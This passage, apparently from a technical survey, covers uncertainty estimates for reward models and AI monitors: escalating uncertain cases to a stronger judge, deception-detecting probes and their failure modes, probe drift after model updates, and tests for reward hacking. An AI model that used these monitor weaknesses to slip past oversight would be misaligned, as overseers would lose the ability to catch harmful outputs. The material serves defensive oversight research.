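*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration. It gives each reply an interval of plausible rewards and counts a preference between two replies as confident if their intervals do not overlap. The most useful figure for oversight is the share of preferences that are both confident and wrong. Model size and the starting model affected the results most, and *RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling. A developer may therefore gain more from a better starting model than from a different posterior. The comparison stops before optimisation, so it does not test whether any method would catch reply C.

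More complex methods sometimes outperform temperature scaling. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies models that score each step of a solution to a visual reasoning problem. Its method trains an ensemble on 80% of the data and a second network on the rest. The method's Brier score (lower is better) averaged 0.123 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.167 for a rival method, QR-PRM. Temperature scaling and two other simple corrections did worse than both methods on most measures. The result supports uncertainty methods for reward models, but this one is far more complex than a last-layer posterior.

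*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty like the one above, but measures distance from the replies that the model gave before reinforcement learning, and computes the covariance from their features. This method needs no preference labels, but it penalises any unusual change in the replies, including an improvement.

### Sending unsure cases to a better judge

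Escalation uses the uncertainty estimate to choose which outputs a reviewer checks. In an invented example, a monitor reads 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and misses 20 of the harmful ones. A reviewer has time to check the 500 outputs (5%) with the highest uncertainty.

If the uncertainty is unrelated to the misses, the reviewer finds about one of the 20, as they would by checking a random 5%. If 60% of the misses are among the most uncertain 5%, the reviewer finds 12, and the other eight harmful outputs still get through. The reviewer then finds one miss for every 42 outputs checked, instead of one for every 500.

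AUROC alone does not show which of these outcomes to expect. If the 12 misses are spread evenly through the top 5% and the other eight through the rest, the AUROC is about 0.78. But if the uncertainties of misses and other outputs follow two bell curves of equal width that give the same AUROC, the top 5% contains only about six misses. An overseer needs to know how many misses are among the cases that someone can review.

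Xu and colleagues tested escalation with an SNGP output layer, the last-layer Gaussian process described in the section on fixed features. They trained a model based on Llama-3.1-8B to choose the better of two replies, and sent pairs with high uncertainty to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The two benchmarks differ from the training data, and RM-Bench deliberately makes the worse reply look more polished. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

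| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | No judge | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Judge on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 87.3 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

Sending uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than sending random ones in every row. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs this way closed most of the gap to the judge. On RM-Bench, the advantage was only 0.2 points when the judge saw 2% of the pairs, which is closer to what human reviewers could handle. The small model got about a third of the RM-Bench pairs wrong, so this benchmark could not have shown a twelvefold concentration of errors like the one in the invented example.

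The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending it 719 uncertain pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. In almost the same time, it could assess 1,270 random pairs, with 89.1% accuracy. Selecting pairs by uncertainty therefore still beats random selection when the two are compared by time instead of number of calls.

Xu and colleagues did not test plain confidence, which would send a better judge the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. They argue that such pairs may reflect real disagreement between people, which a better judge cannot resolve. That is plausible, but a pair can also be close to 50% because it is hard for the small model. Without a comparison to plain confidence, the table shows that the uncertainty is informative but not that the SNGP layer is worth adding.

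They also used the escalation system to train a language model. When the system sent about 18% of pairs to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. It won 28.5% when the judge got random pairs and 28.1% without a judge. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the gain could be due to chance.

### Probes as monitors

Many monitors that need little compute are linear probes on a model's hidden activations. According to *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), probes from 2025 detected strategic deception with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but sometimes responded to the topic of deception instead of an intent to deceive. Such a probe might flag an honest summary of a fraud trial and miss a lie in a cheerful sales message. If its training data contained many trials and many sales messages, a posterior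 over its weights could give both wrong predictions low variance.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested probes on new kinds of input. The probes use the activations of a language model that is judging answers to estimate the probability that its verdict is right. They were better calibrated than the confidence the judge states in words, both on familiar datasets and on most unfamiliar ones. The exception was RewardBench, a fairly easy benchmark, where the probes' confidence was too low. Underconfidence is a safe error when a wrong verdict would do serious harm, but it can also send many correct verdicts to review.

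The experiments with judges support the probabilities these probes give, but they did not test a posterior over the probes' weights, which the section on generated text suggested as a way to find inputs with too few labels.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about another kind of shift, which happens when the monitored model is updated. The variance formula shows one way a threshold could fail. If an update makes every feature 20% larger and the developer keeps the old probe and its posterior, every variance rises by 44%. A threshold that used to send 5% of outputs to review will then send more, even if the outputs are the same.

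### What a cheap head offers

The first argument for a last-layer posterior is that it needs little memory and computation. With 4,096 features, its covariance matrix takes 67 megabytes. Each output needs about 17 million extra multiplications, roughly 0.2% of what a seven-billion-weight model needs for a single token. An overseer can therefore compute the uncertainty of every output. In the RewardBench test, by contrast, sending every pair to the judge took 1,113 seconds, compared with 107 for the small model alone.

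A last-layer posterior also leaves the reward model unchanged. Bergna and colleagues list last-layer Laplace as a method that changes a network's average predictions and is not ready for very large models. Neither objection is strong for a reward model. Its output is linear in the final weights, so the posterior mean is exactly the original reward, and because it has a single output, the posterior needs only one matrix. A developer can add the uncertainty estimate to a finished reward model and later remove it.

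Using uncertainty to escalate cases for review is safer than using it to penalize rewards in training. If the uncertainty estimate is worthless, the reviewer has in effect checked a random sample, which still finds an occasional case the monitor missed. The reviewed cases can also become new training labels for the monitor, reducing its uncertainty where it was highest. A worthless penalty does more harm because the language model learns from the distorted rewards.

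### Tests to ask for

An overseer should estimate what share of the monitor's misses would reach a reviewer, given the number of cases reviewers can check. A precise estimate requires many known misses. If 12 of 20 reach a reviewer, the estimated share is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%. If one in 500 outputs that the monitor passes is harmful, finding 100 misses by random checks means labelling about 50,000 of these outputs. Planting known harmful examples takes less labelling, but these examples tend to resemble harms the monitor has already learned to detect.

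To test on shifted data, the developer can remove all examples of one kind of harm from the training set, refit the monitor and its posterior, and count how many of the harmful outputs the monitor newly misses reach review. Repeating this with other kinds of harm shows whether a good result was luck. The test should also include new kinds of harmless output, because a posterior that is uncertain about everything new will fill the review queue with them.

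Comparing the posterior with plain confidence requires the same number of reviews for each method. If confidence alone finds 11 misses and the posterior finds 12, the posterior has added one. Temperature scaling is a separate baseline only when the size of the probabilities matters. For a yes-or-no monitor, it does not change which cases are closest to 50%, so the same 500 cases go to review. Similarly, dividing all of a reward model's scores by the same positive number does not change which of $n$ replies scores highest.

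A penalised reward also needs a test after optimisation. The developer should optimise equally hard with and without the penalty, then have either people or a model trained on other data compare the results. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models showed less reward hacking than one trained without those preferences. Simple counts, such as the share of replies written as lists, can reveal changes that an evaluator happens to score highly.

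To test whether the uncertainty estimates themselves help, the developer can also shuffle the penalties among the replies to each prompt and repeat the search. Shuffled penalties still weaken the optimisation, which may reduce reward hacking on its own. If they work as well as the original penalties, the benefit did not depend on which replies had high posterior uncertainty.
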